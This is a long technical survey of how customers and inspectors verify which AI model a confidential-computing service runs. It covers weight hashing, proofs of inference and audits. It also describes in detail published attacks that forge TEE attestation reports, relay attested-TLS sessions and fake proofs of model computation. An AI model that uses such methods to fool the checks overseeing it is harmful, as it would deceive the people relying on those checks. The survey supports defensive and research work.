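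Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose hashing the model on the GPU. Their software splits the model into chunks, hashes many of them in parallel and combines the results into a Merkle tree. If the model is larger than the GPU's memory, the software loads and hashes one chunk at a time. GPU memory can supply a terabyte or more per second, compared with about 100 gigabytes for CPU memory. Copying the weights to the GPU is slower. Over a single PCIe 5.0 link at 32 gigabytes per second, 400 gigabytes would take at least 12.5 seconds, but the weights have to be copied there anyway.

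So their claim that GPUs can cut the time to hash a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds is plausible, but they publish no timings. They list hardware attestation, which depends on TDX Connect, as a future feature. Without that attestation, their design can't prove to a remote verifier that the GPU computed the hash correctly.

### Changes after the check

Suppose the serving program opens the weights file, hashes it, gets 7c3e and closes it, then reopens it to load the model. The cloud company owns the disk, so it can supply M the first time and a smaller model the second time. The report will contain 7c3e, and the measured program will have followed its code exactly. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

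Spoczynski and Melara want to remove gaps between checking a file and loading it, but their sample loader has one. It reads the file to hash it, then gives the file's path to PyTorch, which opens the file again. The loader in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) instead keeps the checked bytes in protected memory and passes them to the inference software.

That loader also checks the settings, the tokenizer (which converts text into the units a model reads) and any LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise a model). For a layer with input h and original weights W₀, an adapter changes the output from W₀h to W₀h + λB(Ah), where A and B are the adapter's matrices and λ is a scale. The system normally uses λ = 2. Setting λ = 0 disables the adapter without changing the hashes of the original weights or the adapter. A verifier who wants to know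 which model ran therefore needs the settings as well as the weights.

Training data pose a similar problem when they are too large for protected memory. PAL\*M hashes each record as the program reads it, so the disk's owner can't change the record between the check and its use. But training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary chain of hashes would give a different result each time. PAL\*M multiplies the hashes together instead:

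H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

Here dᵢ is the record at position i and q is a 2,048-bit prime. The factors can be multiplied in any order, but a record supplied from the wrong position changes the product. The computation takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record. It added 24 minutes to a 401-minute training run of GPT-2, a small language model. When the dataset fitted in memory and a single hash was enough, the added time was about three seconds.

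### Following the program as it runs

Even if every file is correct when it loads, an attacker may be able to exploit a bug while the program runs. A GPU program is called a kernel (no relation to the operating system's kernel), and to run a model, the CPU launches a long series of them. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes several attacks that a check at loading would miss. An attacker could overflow a buffer inside a kernel and divert it to other code, launch a different but legitimate kernel, or change the number of threads so that the kernel computes something else. For instance, an attacker could replace a robot's obstacle detector with another approved model that usually reports no obstacle.

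To detect these attacks, the authors (most of them at NVIDIA) built WarpGuard, which records the path the program takes. Beforehand, a trusted machine maps the legitimate jumps between blocks of code in each kernel. It also lists which kernel each launch point in the CPU program may start, and with how many threads. While the program runs, added code logs the path, and a verifier compares the log with the map. GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, that normally execute the same instruction together. One thread can therefore log for the whole warp, which makes the log up to 32 times smaller.

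In one test, the attack made a kernel call a function that added 10 to a number instead of one that added 1. Both functions belonged to the approved kernel, so a list of approved code would not have caught the attack. The verifier caught it because the map had no jump between the two.

Logging every block with WarpGuard made eight AI models run 15.5 to 120 times slower on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. Logging only function calls reduced the slowdown to between 1.9 and 6.9 times. Lindenmeier and colleagues consider that acceptable for some safety-critical devices, but it would be hard to justify in a data centre.

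The prototype also trusts the operating system and GPU driver, collects the CPU's path without checking it, and relies on a person to compare the launches with the rules. It can't handle kernels that AI software compiles at run time. It identifies kernels with FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash that offers no real protection against someone who constructs a different kernel with the same hash.

### Knowing what a hash refers to

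The hospital can verify that the image hashes to 2b6f without knowing what the image contains. Even if the company publishes the source code, the hospital needs to know that this code produced this image. It can't always check this by compiling the code itself, because compiling the same code twice often gives different files. The build tools record things like the time or the order in which they processed files.

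A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the code gets the same hash. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to building the container and packaging the final image. COCOON similarly sorts the weight files and standardises their timestamps before hashing them. If a build isn't reproducible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or using a program that a third party has built and vouched for.

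Few hospitals will rebuild an operating system image before sending a prompt, so they also need a way to benefit from other people's checks. One way is a transparency log, a public list that its operator can add to but can't edit without being noticed. Tinfoil publishes the expected hashes of its firmware, image and weights in a public repository, where an automated process computes the measurements for each release and adds them to such a log. Cohere's customer software accepts new reference values for AMD machines only after checking a signature that ties them to the official release process and a public log called Rekor.

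If customers' software rejects any version that isn't in the log, a company can't give one hospital a special build without leaving a public record. The company can still publish a bad version, so the log only helps if somebody reads it and inspects the code.

### Tying a hash to behaviour

The hash 7c3e identifies a file but carries no information about how the model behaves. If M's publisher saves the same weights in another format, the hash changes even though the model behaves the same. A model with a hidden backdoor also has a valid hash. To connect a hash with behaviour, someone has to test the model and bind the result to the hash.

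*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove which model earned a test score when the model's owner won't share the weights and the auditor won't share the test questions. Each sends encrypted files to a TEE, which runs the test and publishes an attestation linking the hashes of the model, test code and questions to the score. When a user later sends a prompt, another TEE loads the model only if its hash matches the audited one. It returns the answer with an attestation that covers the model, prompt, answer and score.

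The researchers built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, so they compressed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to four bits per weight and ran it on a CPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. They expected a version with a confidential GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. Asad and Grunseid's later results on Blackwell suggest that the overhead could be far smaller.

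The design also lets a TEE certify that it compressed a model from a particular original, so that an audit of the compressed model can count as evidence about the original. The certificate proves only the compressed model's origin, and the two models may behave differently. In the prototype's tests, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the original 58.9%, though the two also ran with different context sizes.

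PAL\*M extends the idea to other operations. For each one, it hashes the inputs and outputs and puts those hashes in a TDX report, together with the name of the operation and the requester's challenge. If the operation used a GPU, the evidence includes the GPU's attestation too. The operations include preparing a dataset, training, fine-tuning, compressing a model, scoring it on a benchmark and answering a prompt. A verifier can chain the results, for example to show that an answer came from a model that someone had fine-tuned on a particular dataset. (Whether regulators could use such proofs about training is a separate question.)

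The overhead depends mostly on how much work each proof covers. For a single prompt to the Llama model, the total time rose from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, partly because the weights had to be hashed. For a session of 50 prompts, it rose from 227 to 256 seconds. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a tool for finding flaws in security protocols, but they excluded physical attacks and side channels (leaks through signals such as timing). They also assumed that the weights fit in one GPU's memory, which isn't true of the largest models.

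Such audits have attracted commercial interest. Tinfoil (2026) worked with a researcher at Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, on evaluations that run an auditor's test on a lab's weights inside a TEE and release only the agreed results.

A user may learn little about safety from a correct proof, as Jin and colleagues' guardrail system shows. Its content filter, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe items in their test, and 41% of the items it flagged were safe. The guardrail's code is public, so a dishonest developer can practise against it until harmful answers get through. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. Running inside the TEE made responses 25–38% slower and raised the server cost from $0.0104 to $0.192 an hour.

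### Proofs that need less trust in hardware

Everything so far depends on chips from Intel, AMD, NVIDIA or Amazon working as advertised. A checker with a copy of M could instead rerun a sample of the requests and compare the results. GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on their software and on how they group requests, so the comparison has to be approximate. In the TOPLOC system, the provider supplies a fingerprint of the model's intermediate values, and the checker tests whether its own values are close enough. Rerunning 1% of requests should add roughly 1% to the computing bill. But *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the checker needs the weights, the full text (including any hidden instructions) and the random seed. The hospital has none of these if M is a closed model, though an inspector might get them.

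Some newer methods avoid the rerun. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report in *TensorCommitments* that their method adds 0.97% to the provider's time for LLaMA2, and that checking takes 0.12% of the inference time. In the method from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals a small sample of them. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12 milliseconds. A full cryptographic proof with an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds.

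A full proof shows that committed weights produced a given output, and the checker doesn't need to see the weights or trust the chip. If it reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof. These proofs have become much cheaper, but they still cost far more than attestation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights.

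Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. According to Solberg, it handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100, in windows of 1,024 tokens, though by default each proof checks only one output token. Song puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times the time a normal server needs to process the same input.

Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because the proof needs exactly repeatable results. In Sable's main test, the converted model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A provider would have to serve the converted model for the proof to apply to what customers receive.

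Song's own system keeps the original arithmetic and saves work by proving only random parts of the computation. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, k random checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, that is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, small enough to stop a provider who cheats and retries an enormous number of times. But a provider who skips slightly less than half of the work can still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 691 checks in each of three categories and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. Even at the 50% threshold, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

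*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows that a provider with secret weights can commit to a model of the advertised size in which most of the weights are zeros or simple patterns that contribute nothing. The provider then computes only the much smaller model inside it, and the proof is still valid.

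## How have attackers forged attestation reports?

When the hospital traced M's weights to a signed answer, it assumed that nobody had stolen the CPU's attestation key and that the CPU measured the virtual machine correctly. Researchers have broken both assumptions on current server processors. An attacker who steals the key can write any report and sign it on a laptop, and one who doesn't have the key may still be able to change the measurement that the real chip signs.

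Some of these attacks require someone to open the server and attach a device to its memory. Others require only control of the host's software, mainly the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server). A cloud company controls both, and Intel and AMD design their TEEs to withstand attacks by someone with that control.

### Reading a key through encrypted memory

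A server's main memory is on modules outside the processor, and anyone who opens the case can reach the wires connecting the two. The processor therefore encrypts protected data before sending it to memory. An interposer is a small board that fits between the processor and a memory module and can monitor or alter the traffic.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) traces the weakness of this encryption to Intel's effort to protect more memory. Intel's older TEE, SGX, protects part of a program (called an enclave) rather than a whole virtual machine. On PCs, it could protect up to 512 megabytes and detect altered or outdated data. To protect a terabyte on servers, Intel dropped those checks and made the encryption deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. For example, suppose a memory location holds only "yes" or "no", and "yes" encrypts to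 b7. An observer who sees b7 once while knowing the answer is "yes" can recognise every later "yes" there without decrypting anything.

That is enough to steal an ECDSA key. To sign a message with hash z, the signer picks a secret one-time number k. The signature is a pair (r, s), where r depends on k and

s = k⁻¹(z + rd) mod n.

Here d is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone who has the signature and learns k can solve for the private key:

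d = r⁻¹(sk − z) mod n.

Careful signing software takes the same time whatever k is, so timing it doesn't reveal k. But to compute r, the software fills a table with multiples of a point on the curve and then picks one entry for every few bits of k. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertexts of the table entries during a single signature and matched each picked entry to one of them, which revealed those bits of k.

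Two earlier attacks used interposers on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. In one, WireTap, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue built a similar dictionary of ciphertexts and extracted the key that signs SGX reports. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the extraction took under 45 minutes. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the key would let any hacker pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code without SGX's protection.

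Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, alters memory traffic. Its interposer makes two addresses refer to the same memory cell, so an attacker can move encrypted data from one protected area to another or put old data back. Intel and AMD processors check for such duplicates at startup, but Battering RAM creates them later (The Hacker News, 2025). According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, this gave the attackers full read and write access to SGX enclaves for under $50 in parts.

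### A stolen certification key and a borrowed GPU report

Newer servers use DDR5 memory, which is faster and harder to tap. Earlier work had put the cost of a memory-tapping setup at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on WireTap, built a DDR5 setup for under $1,000 using second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron.

The researchers targeted a more powerful key than the one WireTap extracted. On an Intel server, one enclave signs reports with an attestation key. A second enclave, which both SGX and TDX depend on, certifies that attestation key with a provisioning certification key, for which Intel issues the certificate. The researchers extracted the certification key from a machine that Intel rated "UpToDate", its fully trusted status. They could then generate their own attestation keys, certify them and sign any SGX or TDX report they wanted.

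A forged report would make every later step useless for protecting the hospital. The attacker can put 2b6f, the hash of the approved image, in the report, along with a public key whose private key the attacker holds. The hospital then encrypts its records to that public key and accepts any answer signed with the private key.

The GPU check doesn't help either, because the verifier relies on the CPU's report to tie the GPU to the virtual machine. Chuang and colleagues tested this on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running containers inside TDX. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and a notebook program and a chatbot interface passed NVIDIA's check while running outside any TEE. The GPU report was genuine, and its nonce would not have exposed the trick, because a GPU signs whatever nonce it receives.

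On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD has a feature that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it can't stop someone who is tapping the wires. The stolen key belonged to a program and wasn't AMD's attestation key. This kind of theft could still matter to the hospital, because the serving program signs M's answers with its own key. Whoever steals that key can sign answers that M never gave, while the machine's attestation report remains accurate.

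### Making the processor read old memory

In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues forged a report without stealing any key. Their attack exploits the encrypted memory's lack of a check for outdated data. If an attacker blocks a write, the old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly.

The interposer causes an error in a write command and blocks the signal that would report the error. The memory module discards the command, and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. The parts cost $159. Installation takes minutes, and the attacker then works entirely in software.

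The forgery on Intel TDX takes four steps:

1. The attacker starts a virtual machine with any software they like and puts prepared data in memory.
2. Intel's trusted firmware sets up a table that determines which memory this virtual machine can reach. It tries to fill the table with empty entries, but the interposer drops those writes, so the prepared data stays.
3. With the false table, the virtual machine can reach the record that holds its own launch measurement. It replaces the measurement with 2b6f.
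4. The virtual machine requests a report, and the firmware signs one containing 2b6f.

The forged report has a valid signature, and the signing key is still secret. TDX has an optional mode with stronger integrity checks, but these only detect tampering between virtual machines with different encryption keys. The attacker changes the record of their own machine, so the forgery works with or without this mode.

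In the default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues could also switch someone else's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt. They then copied its memory and restored its original settings, and its attestation status never changed. DDRop also interferes with AMD's protected machines, but the team demonstrated forged reports only on Intel's.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first interposer to alter traffic on DDR5. DDRop runs at full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down to suit its old equipment, and an alert customer might notice the slowdown.

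### Extracting AMD's root seed with software

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) stole the secret behind AMD's attestation keys without physical access to the server. They attacked EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP.

AMD had designed SEV-SNP to limit the damage from this kind of theft. In its earlier systems, each chip had one fixed signing key, so an attacker could install old, vulnerable firmware, steal the key and then claim to be running the newest version. With SEV-SNP, a security processor inside the chip derives a separate key for each firmware version by hashing a root seed repeatedly, with fewer hashes for newer versions. As with Caliptra's storage keys, someone who steals an old version's key can't compute a newer one.

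Shen and Qin first needed to run their own code on the security processor. On Milan, AMD's signature covers the encrypted firmware file but not the decrypted code. They tampered with the decryption key so that a correctly signed file decrypted into an instruction that jumped to their program. AMD had disclosed this flaw in 2021 and responded by raising the firmware's version number. An attacker could still break into the old firmware but would get only the old version's key. Shen and Qin agree that the defence was sound by itself.

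It failed because of a second flaw. The fuses that hold the root seed are protected against reading but not against writing. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back. If an attacker sets one bit to 1 and the derived key changes after a restart, the bit must have been 0. If the key stays the same, it was already 1. Repeating this for all 256 bits reveals the seed. The process leaves every bit in the chip's seed set to 1, but the attacker has the original, which AMD's certificates match. AMD had built in an error check that would have made this attack much harder, but it was switched off.

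With the root seed, Shen and Qin can forge reports for every firmware version, including ones AMD hasn't released, so a new version number no longer stops forgeries. AMD can't replace the flawed boot code because it is fixed in the silicon, and an attacker can always reinstall the old firmware. Shen and Qin propose write protection for the fuses and an error check that nobody can turn off. Newer generations (Zen 4 and Zen 5) also check the decrypted code, so the first step of the attack doesn't work on them.

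### Misdirecting AMD's security processor

A modern AMD server processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by a network called Infinity Fabric, which carries reads and writes to their destinations. The BIOS sets up part of the routing. This was safe when the BIOS was trusted, but under SEV-SNP the attacker may control it. A group at ETH Zurich, publishing as XCA, presented four attacks based on this problem at conferences in 2026.

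When SEV-SNP starts, the security processor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) used a malicious BIOS to redirect those writes. The table stayed empty, so it didn't keep the hypervisor out, and the team could forge reports. XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026) describes how the hypervisor can get the security processor to change the chip's configuration, with the same result. A third attack, Staleus, makes the security processor and the main processor cores read different contents from the same memory, according to pipogipo1's summary, *Third Interconnect Attack to Break AMD SEV-SNP*.

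The fourth, Mior, redirects both the security processor's reads and its writes to the memory of a graphics card the attacker controls. The researchers believe that the security processor reads the table back to check it, so lost writes alone would cause an error. The card can avoid this by returning the expected values. XCA's *Mior* (2026) classes this as a software-only attack because the attacker doesn't need access to the memory wires. The attacker does need a suitable card in the server, but AI servers have many cards.

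The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the startup finished without errors even though part of the real table was missing. The researchers then turned on debugging in a protected virtual machine and could read and change its memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, and AMD's security processor signed reports that described the harmless one.

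AMD accepted BreakFAST as within the scope of its protections and issued an advisory. For Mior, AMD lists security firmware dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers a further update in December. Customers then have to get a new BIOS from their server's maker. These are ordinary, fixable bugs, but there will probably be more. XCA says the fabric's settings are spread over dozens of components and are too complex to test exhaustively.

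| Attack | Access needed | Hardware affected | What the attacker gets | Is a patch enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Memory wires | Third-generation Intel Xeon | The key that signs SGX reports | No |
| Battering RAM | Memory wires | Third-generation Intel Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP on DDR4 | Control of protected memory | No, though newer Xeons have a mode that helps |
| TEE.fail | Memory wires | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Intel's certification key for the machine; on AMD, keys inside a virtual machine | No |
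| DDRop | Memory wires, briefly | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | On TDX, a signed report with a false measurement | Doubtful, because the encryption can't detect old data |
| Milan seed extraction | Host software | AMD EPYC Milan | The seed for every version's key | No |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | AMD Zen 4 and Zen 5 | A signed report with a false measurement | Probably |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a card | AMD Zen 5; possibly Zen 3 and Zen 4 | A signed report with a false measurement | Probably, once server makers deliver it |

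### Changing memory after the measurement

An attacker could also leave the report unchanged and alter what the chip computes afterwards. With Rowhammer, a program can do this without permission to write to the targeted memory, by accessing one row of memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip.

The University of Toronto's GPUThor attack flips bits in the memory of NVIDIA workstation cards even when error correction is on. NVIDIA had recommended error-correcting memory as the solution in July 2025, after the same team's earlier GPUHammer attack. This memory repairs one flipped bit in a small chunk and detects two, but three flipped bits can look like one, which leads it to "repair" the wrong bit. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that hammering one section of memory for a day, with error correction on, caused 11 errors that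 the card detected and one that it didn't.

If that one undetected error landed in M's weights, the attestation report would still show 7c3e. Dm-verity wouldn't detect the error, because it checks the weights when they are read from disk. So a measurement taken at loading doesn't guarantee that memory stays unchanged afterward, even when nobody has broken the access controls.

The practical threat to attested AI looks small for now. The researchers tested four cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, all with GDDR6 memory. The attack hasn't been shown on data-centre GPUs such as the H100, which use another kind of memory. The attacker also has to run a program on the same GPU. Each of the 11 detected errors stopped all work on the card until someone reset it, which is hard to miss. Random bit flips might sabotage a model, but they are a poor way to swap M for a cheaper one.

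### Whose job is physical security?

Intel and AMD don't regard the interposer attacks as failures of their products. AMD says it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel takes the same position (*TEE.fail*, 2025). In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) adds that it stated the limits of its memory encryption in 2021 and won't register the attacks as vulnerabilities.

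Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers use TEEs because they don't trust the operator. The vendors assume a data centre whose operator keeps intruders away from the machines. But some blockchain networks admit any computer that presents a valid report, wherever the computer is and whoever owns it. One of the systems they broke, BuilderNet, handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a dishonest operator could use BuilderNet's secrets to trade ahead of other people undetected.

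Both sides have a point, depending on whom the customer fears. If the hospital is worried about hackers who take over the cloud company's software, locked doors and guards are a reasonable defense against interposers. They don't help if the hospital suspects the company itself, which controls access to the building. The inspector is in the worst position, because an AI company that wants to deceive a government could have months alone with its own servers and could easily afford to spend $1,000. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention technicians, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel access.

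Better memory encryption would solve much of this, but it needs new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update (a patch to the processor's internal instructions) can't change the encryption engine in existing CPUs. Intel recommends the stronger integrity mode on newer Xeons against attacks like Battering RAM, though DDRop can forge a report in that mode too. WireTap suggests several defences, according to SecurityWeek, such as mixing enough randomness into each encrypted block and encrypting the signature inside the report. Encrypting the signature would work because computing d requires r and s as well as k.

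Until there is new hardware, the main defence is to find out where the chip is. Some deployments now check that a processor is in a known cloud data centre, or accept only specific processors from an approved list. Intel also suggests that owners show which machines' certificates they hold, so that customers can judge the physical security. These measures stop a stranger from using a key stolen from a machine in a garage. The owner of an approved data centre could still forge reports, so an inspector would need some way to check the servers in person.

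### One stolen key, many false machines

A signature doesn't show where it was made, so an attacker who has stolen a key no longer needs the chip it came from, or any TEE. Ten thousand ordinary servers could each answer a hospital's nonce with a freshly signed report, and each report would pass verification. Intel's certification key makes this especially easy because it can certify a new attestation key for every fake machine.

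All those reports would trace back to the same processor, so a verifier that received them all might detect that one chip seemed to be in 10,000 places. But each hospital usually sees only the reports for its own connection, so detecting the fraud requires a central verifier or customers who compare their reports.

Once the manufacturer learns of the theft, it can revoke the chip's certificate, and every false machine that relies on the certificate will then fail the check. But the theft is hard to detect, because the interposer in TEE.fail is passive and the machine it was attached to kept its "UpToDate" rating. If the thief uses the key sparingly, the manufacturer may never find a reason to revoke the certificate.

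If the key leaked through a software bug, the manufacturer can fix the bug and move every chip to new keys. *SGX.fail* describes how Intel does this with microcode updates and new provisioning. Verifiers must then reject reports from the old version, or attackers can keep using the stolen keys. This method works only if the thief can't get the new keys too. On Milan, a thief with the root seed can derive all of them, so AMD would have to revoke individual chips. Since someone could have stolen the seed from any Milan chip without being detected, a cautious verifier should probably reject the whole generation unless it trusts everyone who has ever controlled the machine. New keys also don't help much after a physical attack, because the owner can extract them the same way.

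DDRop and Mior falsify the measurement without exposing the key, so revocation is the wrong defense against them. Verifiers can counter Mior by requiring repaired firmware, because AMD's reports include the firmware version. No repaired version is available yet for DDRop.

Someone who steals a key today can also sign a report that appears to come from last year. The nonce protects only a verifier who chose it at the time and kept a record. An inspector who wants to rely on old reports therefore needs proof that they existed before the theft.

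## How can a genuine report still mislead?

Even if nobody has stolen an attestation key or falsified a measurement, the hospital can draw the wrong conclusion from a genuine, accurate report. The report may describe a different machine from the one that will receive the hospital's records, or the hospital's own software may skip a check that would have revealed a problem.

### Borrowing an honest machine's report

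Suppose the cloud company has two machines. Machine A runs M from the approved image, 2b6f, inside a TEE. Machine B runs a cheaper model with no protection. The company gives the hospital an address that leads to B, and the hospital connects to it.

1. The hospital sends the nonce 91d4 to B.
2. B forwards 91d4 to A, as if B were a customer.
3. A returns a genuine report containing 2b6f and 91d4.
4. B passes the report to the hospital.
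5. The hospital checks the signature, the nonce and the measurement, finds them all correct, and sends its records to B.

This is a relay attack. The nonce proves that A signed the report after the hospital asked for it, but not that A is on the other end of the connection. An attacker could use reports from one honest machine to get hundreds of others accepted.

The usual defence is to tie the report to the connection. When the hospital traced M's weights to an answer, the report contained a hash of the machine's public key as well as the nonce. B could still pass on such a report, but it couldn't use that public key for the connection without A's private key.

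A diversion attack redirects the hospital's connection to a machine the hospital didn't intend to reach. Suppose someone on the network redirects it to machine C, which runs the approved image in a genuine TEE in a stranger's garage. C's report is accurate and passes every check, but C's owner may have an interposer on the memory. Muhammad Usama Sardar, Mariam Moustafa and Tuomas Aura analysed this kind of problem in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (2026) and attributed it to ambiguous notions of identity. A measurement identifies the software, but the hospital may also care which computer is running it.

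### Attested TLS

Most secure connections on the internet use a protocol called TLS. In the opening handshake, the client and the server each pick a secret number (x and y) and send each other gˣ and gʸ. Each side combines its own number with the value it receives to get a shared secret, gˣʸ, which an eavesdropper can't compute. The server then signs the handshake with the private key that matches its certificate. Both sides derive their encryption keys from the shared secret and the messages they have exchanged.

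Attested TLS adds remote attestation to the TLS protocol. Many versions put the report inside the server's certificate, so that the client knows it has reached a TEE before sending any data. Researchers call this intra-handshake attestation.

*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) tests whether such a report is tied to the connection. It uses ProVerif, a program that analyses a formal description of a protocol. ProVerif assumes an attacker who can read, block, change and resend any message but can't break the cryptography. It tries to prove that the protocol has a given property, or to find an attack that violates it.

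The property requires that when a client accepts a report, its connection has the same shared secret as the connection on which the server issued the report. A relay violates this because the hospital and B share one secret, while A and B share a different one. The researchers also defined two stricter versions, which compare the keys for the rest of the handshake and the keys for the data itself.

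They tested seven kinds of value that a server could put in its report, and none of them prevented relays:

| Value in the report | Who used it | What B needs for a relay |
|---|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, at first | To forward messages |
| A separate attestation nonce | – | To forward messages |
| The early exporter | – | To forward messages |
| The server's public key | – | A's private TLS key |
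| Attestation nonce and early exporter | – | To forward messages |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Contrast, an industry prototype, Meta's updated design | A's private TLS key |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | A draft internet standard | A's private TLS key |

The early exporter is a value that TLS derives before the two sides have a shared secret. Here it depends only on the client's first message, which B can forward unchanged. If the report includes A's public key, B needs A's private key to sign its own handshake with the hospital. The underlying objection in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) is that these values contain no secret shared by the client and the server.

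Private Processing is Meta's system for running AI on WhatsApp messages. Contrast, from Edgeless Systems, runs containers in confidential virtual machines, and Cocos AI lets several parties compute on private data together. In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI's response to the research, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina say that the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the relay attack. The review hadn't used formal methods.

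### How serious is the flaw?

The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) linked that number to Meta and Edgeless, but NVD's official entry, *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, lists only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. Edgeless published a separate advisory for Contrast in July 2026.

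Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding but point out that an attacker would first have to extract A's private TLS key from the TEE, and that Cocos AI creates a new key for every connection. Anjuna, which sells a rival design, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself.

Sardar and colleagues reply that a private TLS key can leak without a break-in. Some systems supply the key from outside while the program runs, and a program can generate a predictable key if its random numbers are poor. A flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors caused an instruction to return insufficiently random values while signalling success. The processor signs the hash of a public key without checking how the key was generated. An attacker with an interposer could also steal the private key, as Chuang and colleagues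 did with a program's signing key on Zen 5.

Meta's original design looks much worse than the others, because a relay against it required no stolen key. In Cocos AI and Contrast, the flaw removes a second line of defence. Sardar and colleagues read too much into the scores when they compare the 7.5 with 5.9 for FABRICKED and none for TEE.fail, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. TEE.fail has no score because Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks, and a relay against Cocos AI might well need to start with something like TEE.fail.

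### Tying the report to the connection

One fix is to attest after the handshake, when both sides can derive the same value, called an exporter, from their shared secret. Suppose the hospital's connection to B gives 4d0a, and B's connection to A gives 88c1. A's measured program puts 88c1, the value for its own connection, into the report. B can forward the report, but the hospital expects 4d0a and rejects it. The fix works even if B has A's private TLS key.

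Miladinovic and colleagues list post-handshake attestation as a long-term option but note that some data would flow before the check is complete. The client could wait before sending anything sensitive, which would add a delay. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a way to shorten the wait. A gate on the client's side holds back the client's last handshake message and all its data while the server attests that gʸ came from inside its protected environment. If the evidence is good, the gate releases the messages. B can't replace gʸ with a value of its own, because the evidence wouldn't match.

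Another approach is to protect the private key better. *Why your RA-TLS private key is the weakest link*, a post on Google Cloud's community site, proposes using an SVSM, a small trusted layer beneath the virtual machine's operating system.

An IETF group called SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) is working on a standard. The work began in the group that maintains TLS, and Sardar (2026) describes SEAT as the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter. Participants disagree about whether to keep attestation in the handshake and add a second check afterwards. Sardar and colleagues see little point in the handshake check, since a long connection needs repeated attestation anyway. That seems right unless the handshake check provides a property that later checks can't, and participants have asked its supporters to name one.

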